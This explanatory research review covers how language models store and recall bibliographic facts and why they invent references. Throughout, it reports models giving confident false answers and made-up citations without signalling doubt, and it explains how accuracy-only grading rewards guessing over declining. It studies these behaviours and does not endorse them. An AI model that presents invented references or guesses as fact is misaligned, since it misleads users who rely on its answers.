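Li compared 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to a model's score. For the mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted scores better than the number used per token. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that one such model, using less than 9 percent of its parameters at a time, stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than an ordinary model. Both results suggest that facts are spread across the whole model.

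Newer models scored almost no better than older models of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models of a given size improved by about 2 points a month.

A new model may explain a field much better than an old one of the same size, because explanation depends partly on reasoning, and still recall no more of the field's references. The gap between recall of consensus and recall of references could then widen with each generation unless models also get larger. If newer models don't store facts more efficiently, the recent fall in fabricated references probably came from larger models, web search or models declining to answer more often.

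### A dispute over the size of closed models

Li also used the trend in reverse, to estimate the sizes of models whose developers don't publish them. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters. Two other researchers then reran the analysis and found serious problems with these estimates.

One problem was that the scoring program, which subtracted a point for each wrong answer, raised any negative score for a tier to zero, although the paper stated that it did not. This helped small models most, because they gave many wrong answers to hard questions. It also flattened the line relating score to size, so a high score seemed to require an enormous model. The critics also flagged 131 questions, or 9.4 percent, as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers had the same name. After they corrected both problems, their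 estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent range from 0.3 to 8.3 trillion.

Li accepted the criticism and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. The revised paper no longer deducts points for wrong answers, leaves out 89 ambiguous questions and reports wide ranges, such as 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

The findings relevant to storage held up much better. The critics still found that scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. They also found no meaningful improvement over time at a given size, even after accounting for differences between developers and trying both scoring methods.

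### Fame does not help every fact equally

Li also found that for obscure places and institutions, models gave the right name 30 percent of the time and the right year 26 percent of the time. For prominent ones, with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, they gave the right name 73 percent of the time but the right year only 47 percent. Only 39 questions concerned prominent places and institutions, so the exact figures for them are uncertain.

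A likely reason is that nearly every text about a famous bridge gives its name, while few mention the year it opened. Texts about a famous paper probably rarely give its page numbers, either.

Similar names can also interfere with recall. Models recognized computer scientists with common East Asian names about 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for those with distinctive names and similar citation counts. Interference between similar facts could explain the gap, but so could questions that don't specify which person is meant. If interference is the cause, some of the missing facts may be stored in the model's parameters but hard to retrieve.

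## Is a forgotten reference missing from the model or only out of reach?

When a model names the wrong authors for a paper, the right names may be missing from its parameters, or the model may have stored them but be unable to recall them when asked that way. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies showed that a model can store facts that it can't recall when asked directly. Newer experiments suggest that this also happens with many rare facts in the strongest models, but it is less clear whether it happens with references.

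### Testing storage and recall separately

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Nitay Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, without search, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, chosen because they are hard to guess and don't change over time. One example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test storage, they recreate the conditions in which the model probably learned the fact. The model receives a Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer would appear, usually about 100 words, and has to continue it. In another version, a question replaces the last sentence. The model gives eight answers to each version, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the answers to either version are right. They turn thinking off so the model has less chance to work out the answer from other facts.

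To count as knowing the fact, the model has to answer four questions without the article. Two give the item that appears earlier in the article and ask for the later one (where did Oasis first play?), and two do the reverse (who first played at the Boardwalk?). More than half of the model's answers to each question have to be right. The researchers ran these questions with thinking off and on, which gives five profiles.

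| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The strongest models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without thinking, and 11 to 12 percent even with thinking.

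The scoring accounts for some of this difference, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. However, GPT-5 still failed on 17 percent of its encoded facts when only the two questions in the article's order counted.

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but it recalled them much less often. It had encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones and 63.3 percent of the rare ones. Multiplying the two rates gives direct recall of about 84 percent of all the popular facts and 60 percent of all the rare ones. Encoding the rare facts as often as the popular ones would have narrowed this 24-point gap by only about 3 points.

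Smaller models do lack many of the facts. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85 percent of them, compared with 23 percent for the 27-billion-parameter model. As the models grew, more of their errors came from facts they had encoded but couldn't recall. This fits the earlier evidence that larger models store more, but it also means a larger model's wrong answer is weaker evidence that the fact is missing.

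### The reversal curse

A model that has learned a fact in one direction often can't give it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Reversal Curse* by training existing models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for some celebrities, and the description always came first for others. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model given a description that had always come second was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

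Training only teaches a model to predict what comes next, so from the sentence about Barrington it learns to get from her name to the film but not from the film to her name. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more training text doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens. A famous fact will appear in both orders somewhere, but a rare one may not. Models did far better on reversed questions when the researchers also trained them on text in reverse order, with names kept intact.

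Training in both directions also helps models cite from memory. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes further training that teaches a model to link a document's content to its identifier and the identifier back to the content. This improved citation precision and recall by up to 32 points over simply exposing the model to the documents, and the two directions worked best together.

Calderon and colleagues found a weaker form of the reversal curse in current models. GPT-5 directly recalled 83 percent of its encoded facts when the questions followed the article's order and 74 percent when they reversed it. In multiple-choice questions, the reversed versions were easier for nine of the 13 models and no harder for the other four. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

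The multiple-choice result has another possible explanation. If "Oasis" is one of the options, a model can work in the direction it learned, starting from Oasis and checking whether the Boardwalk fits. It would then need no link from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

### Why recognizing an answer is easier

Recognizing an answer also takes less information than producing it. Choosing among four options takes 2 bits, while the page range in the thousand invented references took 14. A reference could therefore be partly stored, with enough information for the model to pick it out of a list but not enough to write it.

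Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, observed this intermediate state during training. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts, each in ten wordings. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then asked the models to name the cure and to judge whether a correct statement and a false one were true. Every model learned to judge the statements before it could produce the answers. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge the statements declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

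They found a similar difference in GPT-5.4 with real facts. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score half of the time. It accepted 80 percent of correct scores and rejected 88 percent of false ones, an average of 84 percent. The earlier correction for guessing lowers that average to 68 percent, so the difference between recognizing and producing a score is 18 points instead of 34.

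When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version and continued training, the models produced the new answer but recognized both the old and new answers as correct. A model might likewise accept a reference that mixes details from a paper's preprint and published version.

### How thinking helps recall

If a model has stored a fact but fails to recall it, thinking before answering should help. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts the models had encoded but could not recall without it, and at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking helped more where direct recall was weaker. It cut the gap between popular and rare facts from 21 to 12.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro, and the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2 for GPT-5.

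Thinking helps models answer questions such as where a band first played, which is surprising because there are no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall* with three models whose thinking can be switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. Thinking raised this share for every model and in some cases nearly doubled it, so it brought out right answers that almost never appeared without it.

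The researchers found two reasons why thinking helped, and one was the extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. Repeating the phrase far beyond about 2,000 tokens made the answers worse again.

The rest came from related facts that the model recalled along the way. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when thinking was switched off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers supplied only the facts about the earlier kings. Meaningless text of similar length did not help. Similarly, a model might recall a paper's co-authors more easily after recalling the first author's other papers, although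 the study didn't test references.

This method can also lead a model to wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 41 percent of the first set of questions correctly when all the checkable facts in its thinking were correct, and 26 percent when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

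More thinking does not always improve recall. Davidson and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how often models gave the right sports scores, share prices or lottery numbers. They compared levels of effort, while Gekhman and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, so most of the benefit may come from a small amount of thinking. Related facts are also less likely to help a model recall lottery numbers than kings, and the same is true of page numbers.

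Further training can improve access to stored facts too. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't produce their best reasoning for recall by default, but can be trained to reason better when recalling facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes rewarding a model for its rare correct answers, which made those answers its usual ones without adding new knowledge. This method works only if the model already produces the right answer sometimes.

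An occasional right answer about a reference may be luck. If a model picks at random among 16 plausible years, the chance that at least one of 100 answers is right is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or 99.8 percent. With 16,384 possible page ranges, the chance is about 0.6 percent. A correct page range is therefore much better evidence of memory than a correct year.

### Are references like Wikipedia facts?

There is good reason to doubt that models have encoded anything like 95 percent of references. Calderon and colleagues warn that Wikipedia contains relatively prominent facts and that their results may not apply to other text. Even a little-read Wikipedia article is probably in every large training collection, often in several copies, but many papers are rarely cited, and many citations omit page numbers.

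The storage test also gives the model more help than a typical request for a reference does. A hundred words about a band's early career narrow down the possible venues and contain many cues to the right one. The text before a page range is much shorter, and little of it is connected to the numbers.

An ordinary reference can serve as a rough test of whether a model has stored the page numbers. These usually come last, so a model that has written the right authors, title, journal and volume has nearly all the context in which the pages appeared during training. If it then gives the wrong pages, it has failed a test much like the one Calderon and colleagues used for storage. This suggests that the model never stored the pages, at least in a form it can recall from this context.

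The partly correct references in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* only weakly support this view. For less-cited papers, the model usually got the later fields wrong, but it usually got the co-authors wrong too, and those earlier mistakes may have caused the later ones.

The storage explanation doesn't answer this question either. The rough estimate in the previous section showed that all references could fit in a large model, not that any model has learned them. If a paper is absent from one of the lists that models gave in *Predictable Confabulations*, the model may not have stored it, may have failed to recall it, or may have been able to recall it but listed other papers instead. The study's formula would look the same in all three cases.

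### An experiment that could tell the difference

A better test would choose the papers in advance and ask about each one in several ways, with search turned off. The table uses the page range as an example because a model is very unlikely to guess it correctly.

| What the model receives | What it has to give | What a right answer would show |
|---|---|---|
| A printed reference, cut off just before the pages | The pages | The model has stored them |
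| Only the paper's title | The pages | It can also reach them from a plain question |
| A passage that cites the paper, with the citation removed | The title, then the pages | It can get from a finding to its reference |
| The title and the first token of the page range | The remaining tokens | It has stored them but needs a hint |
| The true reference among three false ones | The true one | It has at least a faint trace |

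*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) applies the hint in the fourth row to general facts. It gives a model only the first token of the answer and compares the result with that of giving a false but equally plausible first token. This separates the effect of the right hint from the effect of getting any hint.

The false references would have to be plausible, because a model could reject an unlikely journal or a page range of strange length without remembering the real reference. Researchers could take the false page ranges from other papers of the same length in the same journal and volume. With four options for each of 100 papers, guessing would give about 25 right answers, and more than about 34 would be hard to explain by luck.

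Other bibliographic fields need further controls. In an alphabetical reference list, for example, the entry before the missing one narrows down the first letters of the missing author's surname. The test should also include papers published after the model's training data ends. The model can't have stored those references, so its score on them would show how well it can do by guessing alone.

The two explanations predict different results for rarely cited papers. If the references are missing from the model, it should do badly on every test, and thinking should help little. If they are only out of reach, the model should still complete the printed references and pick out the true ones, but fail to answer the plain questions. The result might also fall in between, with the model recognizing a reference but unable to complete it in any context.

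A single correct page range is strong evidence that the model has stored it, but repeated failures can't prove that it hasn't, because a different hint might have worked.

### What researchers have tried so far

The closest existing test, in *Abstention vs. Hallucination* (Tilwani, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), uses 12,723 citations in papers from 12 subject areas. In one task, the model receives a title and has to list the authors. In another, it receives a sentence with the citation removed and has to give the cited paper's title. The model can decline to answer in either task.

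Given only a paper's title, the proprietary models declined to name the authors about 35 to 40 percent of the time and were wrong in more than 30 percent of the remaining cases, so they gave the right authors less than half of the time. The citing sentences were harder, and the GPT-4-class models declined to answer for almost 90 percent of them. The models are now old, and a wrong author list could mean either that the model lacked the names or that it failed to recall them. The same is true of the test by Zhong and colleagues.

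Tilwani and colleagues also gave models more information in stages, first the citing sentence, then the cited paper's abstract and finally its authors. These resemble hints, and some models named the paper only after seeing the later ones. But an abstract contains many of the words in the title, so some of these answers may have come from the abstract rather than from memory.

Older tests also used citing passages. *Galactica* (2022) presents a model trained on scientific text. Given a phrase such as "In this paper we use ResNet method" and a marker that opens a citation, the model had to supply the paper. Larger versions did better. In *CiteME*, Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024) asked models to identify the paper cited in a passage. The models were right 4 to 18.5 percent of the time, and people 70 percent.

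In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed about 133,000 citations from recent papers and asked six models to fill the gaps. Depending on the model, 40 to 82 percent of the suggestions matched a real publication, compared with 87 percent of the original citations. But any real publication counted as a match, so the test doesn't show whether a model could recall the one originally cited.

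Two studies tested models on specific bibliographic details but didn't isolate memory. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* gave models the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the full record, with search on. Only 51 percent of the records were entirely correct. In *GIScholarBench*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots the titles of 10,865 geography papers and asked for the DOIs, and vice versa. ChatGPT 5.3 gave the right DOI for 87 percent of the titles when it also received the abstract and keywords. The researchers used the ordinary chat websites, which may search the web, so ChatGPT may have looked up some of the DOIs instead of recalling them.

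There is less evidence on recognition. *GhostCite* tested whether 13 models could judge the validity of 100 references, half of them valid. The models were right only 38 percent of the time on average, although they could search the web. One model reached 56 percent by rejecting all 50 invalid references and 88 percent of the valid ones. These results suggest that the models' answers partly reflected a general tendency to accept or reject references. Asking them to choose the valid reference from a set would remove that problem, because every set would contain exactly one.

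None of these studies appears to test separately whether a model has stored a reference and whether the model can recall it. Cost is probably not the obstacle, since Calderon and colleagues estimate that running their full test on one of the strongest models takes about $500.

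## Why does a model invent a reference instead of saying it does not know?

"I don't know" would be an accurate reply whether a forgotten reference is missing from a model or stored but not retrievable. Models often make something up instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Kalai, the paper's co-author and a researcher at OpenAI.

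| Source | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |
| The real dissertation | Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

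All three answers fit a computer scientist who studies learning algorithms, so the chatbots got the general subject of Kalai's work right. GPT-4o also named the right university and was off by only one year. But every title is wrong, and no chatbot said it was unsure. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues trace them to pretraining, which makes some of them statistically unavoidable, and to the usual way of grading models, which rewards guessing.

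### When good prediction requires invention

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the first version of the statistical argument, which concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which they forecast a 30 percent chance. Roughly speaking, a calibrated language model produces each kind of statement about as often as that kind occurs in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model that assigns too much or too little probability to a group of statements can reduce its prediction error by correcting this.

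People often post about what they had for lunch, where and why, so a good text predictor has to produce such posts too. It has no information about what a particular stranger ate on a given day, so nearly all the posts it generates will be false.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the proof to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

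1. The training text contains no errors.
2. The training examples and the questions the model later receives come from the same source, in the same proportions.
3. Each question has one right answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers. Other facts give no hint of it, and there is only one way to write it.
4. "I don't know" never counts as an error.

Under these assumptions, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

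error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that contain the only answer to their question in the training text. W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. The first assumption favors the model, since errors in real training text would probably add to its mistakes.

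### A billion birthdays

Suppose the training text contains a billion statements of the form "this person was born on this day". Of these, 800 million are about 40 million people who appear 20 times each. The other 200 million are each about a person whose birthday appears nowhere else, so s, the share of statements whose fact appears only once, is 0.2.

The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the share of statements that are a person's only mention to estimate how much the text leaves out. If we remove one statement at random and treat it as the next to arrive, the person in it is new to the remaining collection only if that was their sole mention, which happens a fifth of the time. About a fifth of future questions should therefore concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model can only guess a date at random for these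 people, and it will be right once in 365 times.

With 364 wrong dates per person, the formula gives:

error rate ≥ 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 − δ ≈ 0.19 − δ

A calibrated model would therefore get at least about 19 percent of the questions wrong. This minimum also depends on the amount of text. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be about 0.9 and the theorem would guarantee no minimum error rate.

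The errors can all involve people the model has never seen. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that remembers every answer in its training text, including the 200 million birthdays mentioned only once, yet still has an error rate very close to 20 percent. Those birthdays matter because their number indicates how many similar facts are missing from the text.

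A model could avoid inventing references by saying it does not know, but a calibrated model says this only as often as people do in its training text. People rarely write that they don't know a specific fact, such as a stranger's birthday.

### Why patterns escape

Another theorem by Kalai and colleagues explains why models rarely make spelling mistakes but often get dates wrong. Any model that writes statements can also classify them, by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. If half of the test statements are valid and half are random errors, the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when classifying. Nothing distinguishes the right birthday of an unknown person from a wrong one, so the model misclassifies about half of these statements, and nearly all the birthdays it writes for unknown people are wrong.

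The same reasoning applies to the details within a reference. A model can identify the page range "127–112" as an error, even for a paper that was not in its training data, because the first number is higher than the last. But no general rule can determine whether the correct range is "112–127" or "114–129".

Like the capital of a country, a widely shared consensus is rarely stated only once in the training data. This is the main reason the theorem sets no minimum error rate for it, though the theorem doesn't guarantee a right answer either.

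### Does the theorem apply to references?

Kalai and Vempala do not think references are a good example of arbitrary facts that appear only once in training text. Researchers publish to be noticed, so even a paper that nobody cites often appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several indexes. If few references appear only once, a model has no statistical need to invent them. The 2026 version instead suggests that neural networks are a poor way to store references, since a database of titles built from the same training text would be more reliable.

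The hypothetical field of 10,000 papers described earlier supports this view. About 3,300 to 5,000 of its papers, depending on rounding, are mentioned only once, out of nearly 100,000 mentions, so s is only 3 to 5 percent. In Naser's audit, 17 percent of references did not match any real paper even loosely. The two figures measure different things, but the theorem seems to account for only a small part of the problem.

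However, the theorem allows for a model that remembers everything it has read once, and real models forget. If a model needed ten mentions to learn a reference, papers with fewer would be effectively unseen. In the invented field, those papers receive just under a quarter of all mentions. The least-cited papers may also be missing from the training text, since Zhong and colleagues hardly ever found them in two public collections. The statistical argument is therefore more useful for explaining what a model does once it lacks a reference than for explaining why the reference is missing.

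### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train a model further and compare versions on standard tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess scores higher on average than saying "I don't know".

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a model has a probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs L points, then:

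expected score = p − L × (1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, its average score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, accuracy only | Expected score, wrong answers cost 3 points |
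|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 (a guess among 16 plausible years) | 0.06 | −2.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| "I don't know" | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing invented facts.

OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, to show how an accuracy score can hide errors.

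| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 out of 100 and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

These figures show that a test can favour a model that guesses, but they don't show that such tests taught o4-mini to guess. Researchers could check this directly by training copies of the same model under different marking rules and comparing how often they decline to answer. The explanation is plausible because developers choose between models partly by these scores, but the evidence for it is less direct than for the statistical argument.

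A model asked for a fixed number of references may invent some, because leaving a line blank would mean not following the instructions. All nine models that Chen and colleagues tested gave a smaller share of correct titles when asked for fifteen references than for five. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the share fell from 55 to 34 percent. The first two references in a list were the most accurate, which suggests that the models first listed the papers they recalled best and then had to fill the remaining places.

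Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. When asked for fifteen references, the earlier version got 33 percent of the titles right and the chatbot 34 percent. These similar scores fit the view that the errors begin in pretraining. But because the prompt demanded references, the comparison doesn't show whether chatbot training made the model more or less likely to decline.

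### Are invented answers inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors are unavoidable only for calibrated models fresh from pretraining. They are replying to several writers who have concluded that language models will always hallucinate, a view that the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper seems to support. One could easily build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of answers with a calculator and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. This system would not be calibrated, since it would decline to answer far more often than people do in real text, but users have no reason to want a chatbot that imitates how often people make claims.

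They also argue that a model can avoid errors without being very capable. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, but one that has learned some has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

A model doesn't have to invent references, since it could decline every question, but then it would be useless. In practice, it needs to be able to decline the questions it would get wrong and still answer those it would get right.

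### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience measures knowledge and guessing separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources, on 42 topics in six domains. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score, from −100 to 100, rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize declining. The third figure shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one:

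hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, at 68 percent, and Gemini 4 Carbon first for net score, at 54. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published ones, assuming that the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

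| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than two thirds of the time, while Gemini 4 Carbon mostly declined to answer. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would put Claude Fable 5.1 about nine points ahead and hide its much larger number of wrong answers.

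The hallucination rate can also mislead on its own, because a model that knows little can reach a very low rate by declining to answer almost every question. In October 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 4 percent, for Gemini 4 Argon. On an earlier version of the test, the lowest was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Scores on the test have risen quickly. When it came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The current version omits questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the rise to 54 probably understates the progress. The test covers general factual questions, not references, but the results show that the tendency to guess varies widely even among the strongest models.

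### How a familiar name can prevent a refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, invents an answer or says it does not know. They built a substitute for parts of the model from 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognizable idea, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. They traced how the features influenced one another, then strengthened or weakened some of them in the real model to see whether its answers changed as predicted.

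Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a plain-text sentence about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, that broke off after "plays the sport of". The model continued with "Pickleball", as the statistical argument predicts, since a sport nearly always comes next in such a sentence. When they asked the chatbot the same thing as a question, it replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure, because training had taught it to decline in conversation.

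The researchers found a group of features that lead the model to say it can't answer. These features appear to be active by default in any conversation, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues switched on the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin. The model then named an apparently random sport, or sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave a word suggesting uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

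The same mechanism can produce a wrong reference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked about Joshua Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though less strongly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. The model declined to name a paper by Karpathy when the researchers weakened those features enough, and it invented a paper by Batson when they switched the features on.

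In this case, the model answered because it recognized the author's name, although it could not recall a paper by that author. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that mentions of a name alone do little to teach a model the facts connected with it. If this mechanism is common, models should invent references most often when a question is about a familiar author but a paper they can't recall, and should decline more often when the author is obscure too.

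Several things limit this evidence. The study covers a single model, now two years old, and the researchers say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They had to change the features much more strongly than the model does on its own, and switching on the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. It is also unclear how this mechanism applies to a request for papers on a topic, which may contain no name to recognize.

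### Neurons that go with wrong fields

Chen and colleagues looked for signs of error in individual bibliographic fields. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct its own references to read, with each field marked, and recorded its internal activity at all 64 layers. For each field, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell correct entries from wrong ones, then tested the probe on topics it had not seen in training.

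The probes rated a randomly chosen wrong entry as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 81 to 92 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. A probe trained on one field scored close to chance on the others, at 46 to 59 percent. The model therefore doesn't seem to have a single signal that marks a whole reference as invented, even if Claude 3.5 Haiku has general features for being unable to answer.

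The probes may partly detect entries that merely look suspicious. The probe for years worked best at the second layer, where the model has done little processing beyond reading the year. *GhostCite* found that references with recent years are much more often invalid, so the digits alone would be a useful clue. The probes also read each entry after the model had written it, so they don't show that the model could have detected the error in advance.

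Next, Chen and colleagues measured how much each of about 1.77 million neurons contributed while the model processed a field of a reference. They repeatedly took random halves of the data and kept the neurons whose activity was consistently associated with errors. The number of neurons left ranged from 30 for DOIs to 224 for titles. They then multiplied the activity of one field's neurons by zero or four while the model wrote new references. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

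| Field | Unchanged | Its neurons switched off | Its neurons amplified fourfold | Random neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76% | 83% | 5% | 60% |
| Authors | 18% | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Year | 49% | 47% | 28% | 41% |
| Venue | 41% | 35% | 32% | 35% |
| DOI | 55% | 55% | 38% | 49% |

Amplifying a field's neurons made that field less accurate in every case, which Chen and colleagues consider their clearest evidence that the neurons help cause errors. But amplifying the title neurons also reduced accuracy to zero on authors and to 2 percent on DOIs, so it may have disrupted the writing of references in general. The researchers did not amplify random neurons to check how much of the damage would result from amplifying any neurons.

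Switching the neurons off helped less than the paper's summary suggests. Accuracy rose by about 6 points on titles and authors, hardly changed on DOIs, and fell on years and venues. Each condition used only about 100 references, from ten topics, so the 6-point gain could easily be due to chance. Even switching off random neurons lowered accuracy on titles by 16 points, a surprisingly large effect for at most a few hundred neurons out of 1.77 million. The experiment provides some evidence that these neurons contribute to errors, but little that switching them off would make references reliable.

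### Can a model tell that it has invented a reference?

If a model's internal activity contains information about its errors, its answers might reveal that information without any special tools. In 2023, Agrawal and others, including Kalai, tested this in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* by asking models who wrote papers they had cited. A model that remembers a real paper should name the same authors each time, but if it invented the paper, it has no stored authors to recall, so its answers are likely to vary. Kalai and Vempala count this among several studies in which researchers detected false answers using only the model that gave them.

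Kalai and colleagues tried a consistency check on four leading models from 2025, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer was kept. Otherwise, the model declined to answer. Each model's share of wrong answers in the table is its accuracy minus its net score.

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
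|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and one seventh of the right ones. But every model became less accurate, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. The remaining wrong answers were ones the model had given consistently, and Claude Opus 4.5 still gave them to a fifth of all questions.

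These were general questions, but in Naser's audit, repetition across runs was also a good sign that a reference was real. Repetition doesn't show that every field in the reference is right.

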